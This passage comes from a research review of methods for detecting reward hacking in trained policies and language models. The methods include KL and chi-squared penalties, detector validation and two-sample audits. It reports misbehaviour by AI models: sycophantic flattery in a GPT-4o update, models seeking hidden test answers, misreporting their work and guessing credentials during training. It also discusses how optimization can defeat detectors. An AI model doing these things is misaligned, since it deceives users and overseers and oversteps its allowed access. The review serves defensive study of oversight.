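A test that uses hidden states also needs to take them from the same frozen model for both samples. Training changes the hidden states a policy produces for the same text, so a classifier could distinguish the SFT model's hidden states from the trained policy's almost perfectly, even if the two models wrote identical responses.

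### KL divergence as a warning signal

KL divergence from the SFT model is easy to monitor because the usual training penalty already requires both models' probabilities, but it does not show the direction of a shift. Suppose an SFT model cites a source in half of its answers, and one policy learns to cite sources in 80% of its answers while another learns to do so in 20%. If nothing else changes, both policies have a KL divergence of 0.19 from the SFT model.

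In experiments by Huang and colleagues, an alarm based on KL divergence would have been more likely to flag the better model. Their method moved the policy further from its starting point in KL than ordinary training did, yet the resulting model won more comparisons. With Llama 3, its responses were also about 8% shorter on average, so it did not win by padding them.

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tested whether KL divergence and other signals can predict reward hacking. The experiments compared responses from models about the size of GPT-2 to the same 64 prompts at successive points in training. Abahana counted a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while Claude's rating fell. This happened in 127 of 1,920 cases (6.6%).

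Abahana trained a logistic regression to predict these cases from ten measurements taken beforehand, including KL, response length, repetition and ratings by two language models. It reached an AUROC of 82.1%. Going by the reported precision and recall, it caught 30 of the 38 hacks in the test set but also flagged about 150 other changes, so about five in six of the changes it flagged were not hacks. The same prompts could appear in both the training and test data, so performance on new prompts may be worse.

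The study does not report how well KL predicts hacking by itself. In the logistic regression, KL has a negative coefficient, so higher KL predicts less hacking when the other measurements are held constant. A random forest ranked KL as the second most important measurement, but that ranking does not show whether high or low values predict hacking.

Much of the predictive power may come from regression to the mean. The strongest predictor in the logistic regression is a high previous rating from Claude, and a low previous reward is also among the strongest. If a response gets an unusually high rating partly by luck, the next one will tend to get a lower rating, and an unusually low reward will likewise tend to be followed by a higher one. Together these changes produce the pattern that the study counts as hacking, in which the rating falls while the reward rises, even if the policy is not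 exploiting anything.

The counts from the most aggressive training run also suggest a lot of noise. That run used no KL penalty and had the highest rate of hacking. The table includes only cases where both scores changed.

| | Claude's rating rose | Claude's rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 (counted as hacking) |
| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If rises and falls were equally common and the two scores moved independently, we would expect 30 cases in each cell. Differences from 30 at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. Some of the 37 cases may be real hacks, but we can't tell from the counts alone. Rating the same responses repeatedly would help separate real declines from noise.

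A stronger KL penalty did not consistently reduce the number of cases. There were 12 out of 128 with the strongest penalty, but only 1 out of 128 with each of two weaker ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so this is weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

### False alarms on good but unfamiliar responses

The MOP may avoid some of the false alarms that successful training causes. Policies trained on InfoRM's scores improved on the SFT model while their MOP stayed low, especially on prompts asking for help with ordinary tasks. Most of the trained policies' responses that GPT-4 labeled normal were also close to the SFT responses.

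However, the improved policies may still have been fairly familiar. "Normal" includes both responses that barely changed and responses that became much better, and the plots do not separate the two. Suppose 90% of normal responses barely changed and the other 10% are novel and good. If the test flagged all of the novel responses and almost none of the others, its overall false alarm rate would still be only about 10%.

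To measure this directly, a tester could have people compare each new response with the SFT model's response to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. The tester would then calculate how often the MOP flags the responses people prefer, both overall and among those that differ most from the SFT response in content or style. Measuring this difference by Mahalanobis distance would make the test circular, so the tester would need another measure, such as human ratings of how much the responses differ.

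The prompts also need to include tasks where good responses should look very different from the SFT model's. These experiments mostly involve chat and summaries, where a better response often resembles the original. A model that has learned to solve mathematics problems through long chains of reasoning would be a much harder test, as would one that has learned to refuse dangerous requests that the SFT model answered. Good refusals may resemble the excessive caution that GPT-4 labels as hacking, and the published results do not show how often the MOP flags them.

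## Experiments that use the distance as a training penalty

Distance and hacking could rise together only because both increase with longer training. Researchers can test the connection more directly by subtracting a penalty for distance from the proxy reward and checking whether the true reward recovers. If it does, the distance measures something relevant to hacking, but this doesn't show that the distance can be used to distinguish hacks from improvements.

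### Penalizing unfamiliar states and actions

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their chi-squared bound into a training method called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). The policy maximizes

average proxy reward − λ · √χ²,

where χ² is the visitation-level chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The bound suggests setting λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is its correlation with the true reward.

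Calculating χ² exactly is impractical in a complicated simulator, so ORPO estimates it with a classifier, called a discriminator. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Train the discriminator to tell their states and actions apart. Its raw output d estimates the log density ratio.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's states and actions.
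4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1) from the proxy reward for each state and action.
5. Update the policy on the changed rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose χ² is 4. The penalty is then 2λ for an action in a given state that is 5 times as common under the current policy as under the reference policy, and 14.5λ for one that is 30 times as common. A version based on KL divergence subtracts λ·d instead, so the penalties for the same two actions are 1.6λ and 3.4λ. The chi-squared penalty is much larger for the most unfamiliar behavior. It is also less stable, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap it for any one state and action. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training.

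The experiments used ORPO in the traffic, COVID, insulin and tomato simulators. The traffic reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving, the COVID policy imitates a mixture of handwritten and real government strategies, and the insulin policy imitates a standard insulin controller. For each penalty, the table gives the median true reward over five runs at the strength that gave the highest true reward.

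| Simulator | Reference policy | No penalty | Action-level χ² | Visitation-level χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the severe hacks. In COVID and insulin dosing, however, the action-level penalty did not improve on the reference policy, while the visitation-level penalty did. In insulin dosing, the visitation-level penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in COVID it achieved only 11%. (The tomato result shows that training on the true reward does not always find the best policy.)

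The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot's single response, so the language-model experiment compared chi-squared and KL penalties instead. The proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the unpenalized policy scored 9.16. The best chi-squared penalty gave a score of 16.94, and the best KL penalty gave 16.81.

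The chi-squared penalty was also more consistent across runs than the KL penalty. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with the SFT model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL runs ranged more widely, from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of them hacked the reward.

### How much depends on the penalty strength

Small changes in the penalty strength λ can determine whether ORPO works. In the COVID environment, the visitation-level chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of −27.16 at λ = 0.0008, close to the unpenalized policy's. Doubling λ gave −11.17, the best result for that penalty. In insulin dosing, only three of the seven values of λ tested produced a policy that beat the reference policy.

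Liu and colleagues point out that designers who cannot observe the true reward cannot use it to choose the penalty's strength. The formula for λ has the same problem, since estimating r also requires measuring the true reward.

A designer who doesn't know r could set λ = σ, a penalty at least as strong as the formula requires for any correlation. In theory, because the reference policy has no penalty, the best policy's gain in proxy reward must be at least as large as its penalty, and by the bound its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. But in insulin dosing, λ = σ gave a true reward of −113,300, far below the reference policy's −72,600. The discriminator or the policy optimization was probably too inaccurate for the guarantee to hold.

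### Checking the discriminator

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator in the insulin simulator by comparing its output with the exact log density ratio of the states visited by the learned policy and the reference policy, and the values agreed well. However, the learned policy had already been trained with ORPO, so it had stayed fairly close to the reference policy, which makes density ratios easier to estimate.

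Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO gave the discriminator too few updates in each round, so it underfitted. The policy still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits.

In the COVID and insulin-dosing experiments, they found no such visits, and the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy. They caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

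They also prove that, under some assumptions, the discriminator's expected error shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the sample size grows. Halving the upper bound on that error therefore takes 16 times as much data.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues also propose a robust version of ORPO, which maximizes the worst-case gain in true reward that they derive for a given correlation. With L as the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the two objectives are

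ORPO: L − √(1 − r²) · √χ²

robust version: rL − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − L²).

The robust version weights the penalty more heavily relative to the proxy gain. At r = 0.5, that relative weight is 1.73, compared with 0.87 in ORPO. At r = 0.9, the weights are almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.44. The robust version also subtracts L², the smallest divergence that allows a gain of L, so it penalizes only divergence above that minimum.

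A second variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. The worst-case weights then show which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice.

Both variants had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and similar true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are partly expected, since only the variants were trained on the worst case. The worst-case figures also exclude runs that reach states and actions the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

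A fairer test sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The first variant had a higher average reward than ORPO and less variation over a wide range of correlations in traffic and COVID. The second did best at some correlations, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features absent from its training.

### A penalty in the reward model's representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* penalizes each response for its Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses in InfoRM's internal representation. The policy maximizes

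InfoRM's reward − γ · Mahalanobis distance,

where γ sets the strength. A KL penalty discourages any change in the probabilities of words, even a harmless rewording. The latent penalty allows rewording as long as InfoRM's representation of the response stays about the same.

GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained on InfoRM's reward with the latent penalty, a KL penalty or no penalty. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. The table shows the latent-penalty policy's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points. "Helpful" prompts are ordinary requests for assistance, and "harmless" prompts test how a model handles dangerous or offensive requests.

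| Model | Helpful, against no penalty | Helpful, against KL | Harmless, against no penalty | Harmless, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 44.0 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 45.6 | 25.7 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 34.2 | 15.2 | 4.1 |

On helpful prompts, the latent penalty was far better than the KL penalty but only slightly better than no penalty. Its main advantage there seems to be allowing improvements that the KL penalty prevents. A weaker KL penalty might have narrowed the gap between the two penalties.

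The results on harmless prompts are better evidence about hacking. Policies trained on InfoRM's reward without a penalty still got worse on these prompts late in training, though not on helpful ones. The latent penalty therefore helped most where hacking seemed to remain. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make hacking less common by training on two helpful prompts for every harmless one, instead of equal numbers. The penalty's advantage over no penalty on harmless prompts was then only 8.7 points.

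As with GPT-4's labels, these comparisons would miss a hack whose answers GPT-4 also overrates.

### Source critics in design optimization

Engineers and chemists face a similar problem when testing a design is expensive. They can train a surrogate model on a dataset of measured designs to predict a design's score, then search for the design with the highest predicted score. The surrogate's prediction is the proxy reward, the measured score is the true reward, and the dataset corresponds to the demonstrated outcomes.

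*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) uses a source critic to keep the search near the dataset. The critic is a neural network trained to score designs from the dataset higher than the optimizer's candidates. Its score can change only gradually as a design changes, so the largest possible gap between the two groups' average scores is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between them. This is the average distance that the points in one sample must move to match the other.

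For example, if ramp cars wait 0 and 1 minutes in two human-like runs and 3 and 4 minutes in two optimized runs, the Wasserstein distance is 3 minutes. If the optimized waits were each ten minutes longer, it would rise to 13 minutes, while the total variation distance would stay at 1. The Wasserstein distance can therefore guide an optimizer back toward the dataset even when the two samples do not overlap.

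The search requires a candidate's critic score to be at least the dataset average. It penalizes candidates that score lower and repeatedly adjusts the strength of the penalty. It also retrains the critic as new candidates appear.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next designs to try. The table gives average true scores over ten runs, where higher is better. In the middle columns, each method submits one design for testing, and in the last two it submits 128 and keeps the best.

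| Task | Best in dataset | Plain, one design | Critic, one design | Plain, best of 128 | Critic, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (a mathematical test function) | −13.0 | −11.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Water-repelling molecule | 11.3 | −52.5 | 21.3 | 135.3 | 122.1 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Fluorescent protein | 3.53 | 1.43 | 3.60 | 2.26 | 3.74 |
| Gene expression | 7.12 | 5.65 | 7.51 | 8.26 | 8.36 |
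| Molecule affecting blood cells | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Robot body | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Warfarin dose | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With one design, the critic improved the average score on seven of the eight tasks, and the design chosen with it beat the best in the dataset on six. The method's average rank of 3.8 was the best of the 16 compared, while plain Bayesian optimization averaged 8.8. Some results are very noisy, though. The critic's single-design score on the first molecule task, for example, has a standard deviation of 33.2.

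That molecule task also gives direct evidence that the surrogate is less accurate on unfamiliar designs. The true score penalizes rings of atoms, but only 6.7% of the molecules in the dataset contain a carbon ring and 2.7% contain two or more. The surrogate's typical error was 4.6 over all molecules, 16.5 for those with at least one ring, and 25.5 for those with at least two. In one example, plain optimization proposed a molecule with two rings, while optimization with the critic proposed a long chain without rings, which had a true score of 22.1.

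Yao and colleagues compared their adaptive method with five fixed penalty strengths, ranging from using only the surrogate to using only the critic. The best fixed strength again varied between tasks, and the adaptive method had the best average rank.

### Keeping designs varied

Like an outlier score, a critic judges designs one at a time, so an optimizer can still propose many near-copies of the same familiar design. *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) adds a second penalty, the KL divergence between the proposed designs and the dataset, with higher-scoring designs in the dataset given more weight. This encourages the optimizer to cover the range of good designs in the dataset instead of concentrating on one.

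Diversity here is the average distance between pairs of designs in the final 128, relative to the dataset. With one form of Bayesian optimization, diversity was 47.1 without a penalty, 30.0 with the critic alone and 74.2 with the combined method, so the critic alone made the designs less varied than using no penalty. The critic alone and the combined method produced about equally good best designs, but the combined method's median design was less competitive with those of other methods.

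### A penalty can work without singling out hacks

A strong enough penalty returns the policy to the reference policy, which by definition is not hacking. If a penalty prevents a hack, that is therefore only weak evidence for the particular distance it uses, since smaller updates or a shorter training run might also prevent it. In the fluorescent protein task, optimizing only for resemblance to the dataset, using the critic without the surrogate, gave a single-design score of 3.74, compared with 1.43 for plain optimization.

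Improving on the reference policy is better evidence, because the penalty then allowed some useful changes while preventing the hack. Suppose an improvement gains 4 units of proxy reward at a distance of 1 and a hack gains 10 at a distance of 5. If the penalty is λ times the distance, the improvement has the highest penalized reward whenever λ is between 1.5 and 4. In general, when a hack has a higher proxy reward than an improvement, λ can be set to favor the improvement only if the improvement gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hack does.

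This condition can hold even when the distance does not distinguish hacks from improvements. A second improvement that also gained 10 units at a distance of 5 would have the same penalized reward as the hack, so the penalty would suppress both, and a detector based on that distance would flag both. The condition failed in most of the gridworld cases that Opryshko and colleagues studied.

In the first molecule task, the critic's penalty may have suppressed some of the best available designs along with the bad ones. A single design from plain optimization was usually terrible, but the best of 128 averaged 135.3, higher than the 122.1 with the critic and far above anything in the dataset.

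Comparing two penalties on the same proxy reward is more informative than comparing a penalty with none, because both penalties restrain optimization. ORPO did better than the action-level penalty, which suggests that visitation-level distance tracks harm more closely in those simulators. A stronger experiment would also include a restraint that ignores the demonstrated outcomes, such as early stopping, and compare true rewards when all the methods reach the same level of proxy reward. If the distance penalty still did better, less optimization alone could not explain the benefit.

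### Training against a detector and validating with it

Once a detector's score is part of the reward, a low score is no longer independent evidence that a policy is safe, because training lowers the score directly and can do so without removing the behavior the score was meant to detect. Pan and colleagues warn that detectors need to be robust to this kind of optimization.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* cites a low Mahalanobis Outlier Probability as evidence that its latent penalty reduces hacking. That probability is computed from the same distance that the penalty minimizes, so it should fall whether or not hacking does. The paper's GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because they were not used in training. A low distance would also be weak evidence in ORPO, where the discriminator was undertrained and the penalty did not keep the policy away from states and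 actions that the reference policy never visited.

MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that using a detector only to accept or reject finished models preserves much more of its value than training against it. For example, suppose 20 of 100 training runs produce a hacking policy, and a detector flags 90% of hacking policies and 10% of benign ones. Then 2 hacking policies and 72 benign ones pass, so the share of hacking policies falls from 20% before screening to 2.7% after it.

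Suppose the designers add the detector's score to the reward. Hacking falls by half, to 10 runs in 100, but all 100 policies pass, so the detector no longer helps the designers decide which to reject. A policy that passes is also more likely to be hacking than before, at 10% instead of 2.7%.

Validation requires the designers to discard 26 of the 100 original runs, including 8 benign ones. Repeating the same training process with new random seeds until a policy passes leaves the 2.7% unchanged on average. But if the designers keep adjusting the process in response to the detector's scores, validation gradually turns into training, and they may select for methods that produce hacks the detector misses.

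Designers who use the distance as a penalty can keep a separate test for validation, such as a new classifier trained after the policy's training ends, on features the penalty didn't use. This test would be more informative than the training score, but both could still miss the same problems if they compare the policy with the same flawed demonstrations.

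## Tests run on deployed language models

People already run two-sample tests on commercial language models, mostly to find out whether a model has changed. A company that sells access to an open-weight model might compress it to save money, or watermark its text, without telling customers. Audits for such changes show how many responses a test needs and what causes false alarms, both of which also matter for detecting reward hacking.

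### Is this the advertised model?

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the responses using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their kernel gives responses to different prompts a similarity of zero. For two responses to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If each word is one token, "Paris is the capital" and "Paris is the largest" have a similarity of 3.

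This is a string kernel based on Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. It effectively compares how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss some differences. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", with equal probability in each case. Both models use each word half the time at each position, so the MMD is zero.

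A universal kernel doesn't have this limitation. One such kernel assigns a similarity of 1 to identical responses and 0 to all other pairs. But ten responses of 50 tokens each may include no duplicates, in which case every similarity is 0 and the test can't detect a difference. The Hamming kernel also counts partial matches, so it provides more information from a small sample. Gao and colleagues found that it needed fewer responses than either of the two universal kernels they tried.

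They measured the test's power by asking five models, and altered versions of them, to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. The altered versions were watermarked or had less precise weights. With an average of ten responses per prompt, or 250 from each version, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. It had much less power to detect the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

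The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A difference detected on one task is therefore poor evidence that training targeted that task.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (a provider's service for one model) in summer 2024, covering nine providers and four Llama models. Because 16-bit weights are common and accepted, the test flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. It flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

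Some differences were large: Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the distance does not show whether a service is worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions. Two versions can also fail in different ways, and one of the largest distances was between a version that wrote incorrect code and one that produced nonsense.

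### Hidden prompts and tool choices

Providers often add their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's request. These instructions change the responses even if the provider runs exactly the advertised model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes.

The audit is for agents, which are models that can use tools such as calendars and email. Each of the 20 requests comes with several tools that can do the same job. For example, a request to schedule a meeting might come with three calendar tools. The tester sends each request 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and records which one the model uses. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two models' tool-choice frequencies. The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles labels only within each request.

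The test detected a difference in all 630 pairs of 36 different models and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well in both comparisons, but the two methods gave different results when the researchers added system prompts to five unchanged models. The table shows how many models each test flagged.

| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | AgentProv |
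|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A short generic instruction | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Overall, the false alarm rate was 67% for Model Equality Testing and 7% for AgentProv. These alarms were wrong about which model the provider runs, but the responses may still have changed.

Hidden prompts also seem common in practice. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. When the researchers audited nine OpenRouter endpoints, Model Equality Testing flagged eight and AgentProv flagged two. Nobody outside the providers knows which of these endpoints ran a different model, so the audit cannot show which test was right.

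Widening the null hypothesis is another way to allow for harmless changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest provider may choose its own temperature, system prompt and software, so a test against one reference setup cannot distinguish these choices from substitution. Calibrating a reward-hacking test on benign policies follows the same reasoning.

AgentProv ignores most of what a model writes, which makes it robust but also limits what it can detect. A model that had learned to flatter users might choose between calendar tools as before. A coding agent that had learned to edit its unit tests might also go undetected, since none of the 20 requests gives it an opportunity to do so.

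A change that affects only some responses is also hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a mixture in which a substitute model answers a share ε of requests and the advertised model answers the rest. The squared MMD is ε² times its value if the substitute answered every request. In the AgentProv experiments, the test detected GPT-4o-mini replacing GPT-4o on 60% of requests, but not on 50%. If a hack appeared in 1% of responses, the squared MMD would be one ten-thousandth of its value if every response were hacked.

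Testing each prompt separately can help, especially if a change affects only a few prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this and combines the p-values into one decision about the endpoint. Testing by prompt resembles testing each kind of task separately for a reward hack that only some tasks allow.

AgentProv also describes a small Qwen model trained to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 requests. The test no longer distinguished the two models on those requests (p = 1.00), but it did on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). This supports keeping some test prompts out of training, even if no one is trying to evade the test.

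### Testing for a named behavior

A more direct way to ignore irrelevant changes is to score each response for one behavior and compare the scores. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) does this with a behavior function, which gives each response a number between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, this number is a toxicity score from Perspective API, an automated tool for rating comments.

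The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the behavior has not changed. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Give the next prompt to both the baseline model and the new model.
2. Score both responses with the behavior function.
3. Use a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, to turn each score into a bet. Multiply the wealth by 1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(new score).
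4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the chosen false alarm rate, raise the alarm. For a rate of 5%, this means a wealth of 20.
5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

For example, suppose the baseline model gives a toxic response to 5% of prompts and the new model to 15%, independently of each other. The network has learned to bet that the new model is more toxic. When only the new model's response is toxic, the wealth rises by half, and when only the baseline's is, the wealth falls by half. Otherwise it stays the same. The first case occurs on 14.25% of prompts and the second on 4.25%, so the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

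0.1425 × ln 1.5 + 0.0425 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.028

per prompt. At this rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 106 prompts. The time needed to learn the bet comes on top of that.

If the new model were no more toxic than the baseline, wins and losses would be equally common and the expected wealth would stay at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. This anytime guarantee lets the tester check after every prompt and stop as soon as the alarm goes off. By contrast, running an ordinary 5% test on all the data so far after each of 20 equal batches would give about a 25% chance of a false alarm. The guarantee suits training runs, where people want to check each new version without deciding in advance how many responses to collect.

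### Allowing small changes

The test can also include a tolerance ε, the largest distance between the two models that the tester will accept. This distance is the largest average difference between their scores that any allowed function φ can produce. The tester divides the wealth by e^ε after each prompt, so the wealth grows only when a bet multiplies it by more than e^ε. If the distance is at most ε, the expected wealth never exceeds 1 and the anytime guarantee still holds.

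In the toxicity example, a tolerance of 0.01 would raise the number of prompts from about 106 to about 164, and a much larger tolerance could hide the change altogether. If φ can range from −0.45 to 0.45, the distance between the two models is 0.09, but even the best bet increases the log wealth by only 0.0285 per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.05, the wealth would therefore tend to shrink, even though the distance exceeds the tolerance. Richter and colleagues' theorem that the test eventually detects any change above the tolerance assumes that the network can keep finding bets that win by enough, which it cannot do here.

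One suggested way to choose the tolerance is to measure a change that the tester considers harmless. For toxicity, the tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 8B at two sets of sampling settings. For translation quality, it was 0.0072, the distance between simple prompts and prompts that include examples. This is easier than collecting many benign policies, but a single harmless change may be a poor guide to the others.

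### How well the betting test worked

To test detection, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on unsafe responses and saved ten versions of each during training. With no tolerance and 2,000 prompts per test, they detected nearly 80% of cases even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. They needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

When both samples came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts. But each model had only 24 repetitions, so a rate below 5% means at most one false alarm per model. The theoretical guarantee is stronger evidence than the measured rate.

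The guarantee is less secure with a tolerance, because the tester has to estimate the distance. In two settings where the tolerance was above the estimated distance, the test still raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs. With a true alarm rate of 5%, three or more alarms would occur in about 12% of such experiments, so this could be chance, or the estimated distance may have been too low.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test flagged all five versions. Their average toxicity had risen, so the test had detected a side effect that the people training the model might not have looked for.

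The translation experiment compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. Aya-23-8B performed much better, with an average score of 0.297 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to reference translations, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. The test reacts to change in either direction, so even an alarm about a named behavior may reflect an improvement, and the tester still has to check which way the scores moved.

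### What the behavior function leaves out

The behavior function determines which changes the test can detect, and so does the kernel in tests that use one. A test based on toxicity scores will not detect that a model has started mentioning goblins more often or agreeing with users' mistakes, unless those changes also affect toxicity. Gao and colleagues note that a kernel based only on whether a response passes an automatic check turns their general test into a test for a difference in accuracy.

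The proxy reward would be a poor behavior function for detecting reward hacking, because training is supposed to raise it and an alarm would show only that training had worked. Without access to the true reward, a tester has to name a suspected hack in advance and find a way to score it. Richter and colleagues caution that this remains difficult for complex behaviors such as deception.

Even with a good behavior function, the test can miss rare behavior. It is not designed to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the two models' scores will look the same.

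### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

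Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behavior:

- Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the behavior "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

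OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the model, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. It began a full rollback on Monday.

A general two-sample test would probably have added little. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on changes to personality and helpfulness. If 42 steps of fine-tuning are often detectable, such a test would almost certainly have flagged all five updates. The expert testers had already noticed that the new model was different, but they had no measurement showing whether the difference did harm.

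The A/B test compared two samples, using users' approval as the behavior function. But the new reward also came from users' approval, so the test was likely to share the reward's errors. Comparing the old and new models' sycophancy scores on the same prompts would have been more useful. OpenAI already had research on related behavior, such as emotional reliance, but had not made it part of the release process. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy evaluations and said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

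The incident looks like reward hacking in the sense used here, with the previous version of GPT-4o as the reference policy. OpenAI judged the update to be worse, but it has not published a measurement of the true reward for both versions or shown how much of the change came from the new reward.

The later goblin investigation also began with people noticing something odd, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI decided to check the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Word frequencies before and after the launch were then compared. This was a simple two-sample comparison, but it depended on someone suggesting the right words, and the rise in their use did not look especially alarming at the time.

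### What laboratories report

No laboratory appears to have published a system card or report in 2025 or 2026 that uses a two-sample test between optimized and demonstrated outcomes to detect reward hacking. Laboratories may run such tests internally, but they mostly report how often specific behaviors occur and what problems people find by reading transcripts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes how Anthropic used other models to screen reinforcement learning episodes for reward hacking and related behavior.

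| Behavior in training episodes | Rate for Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task | About 20% | Up to 28% for other recent models in the same environments |
| Doing so and earning a reward for it | About 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models |
| Misreporting its own work | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% for earlier models in the same environments |
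| Misusing or searching for credentials | 0.43% over all its training | No directly comparable figure |

Rewarded cheating is so rare that a general two-sample test would be a poor substitute for a model that looks specifically for cheating. Even with a perfect classifier, an accuracy test would require about 17 million held-out outcomes to detect a hack that appears in 0.06% of episodes and never in the reference sample. A model that looks for cheating can flag individual episodes, but it can also miss some, and it covers only the behavior in its instructions.

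Some of Anthropic's comparisons come close to a behavioral-shift test. Anthropic compared how often Mythos 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 mention being graded, using the same coding tasks and the same judge, and found similar rates. When it tracked these mentions over training, it separated long episodes from short ones, because episode lengths changed during training and models mention grading more often in longer episodes. A two-sample test needs the same kind of control for length.

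Manual review found a problem in Anthropic's computer-use training, in which a model operates software through a screen. Some tasks showed a login page but gave no password, and training rewarded the model for guessing one. In a later evaluation, all the production Claude models tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess credentials every time. A test for credential guessing that compared Mythos 5.1 with any of the others as the reference would therefore have found no difference. After an audit, Anthropic temporarily removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training.

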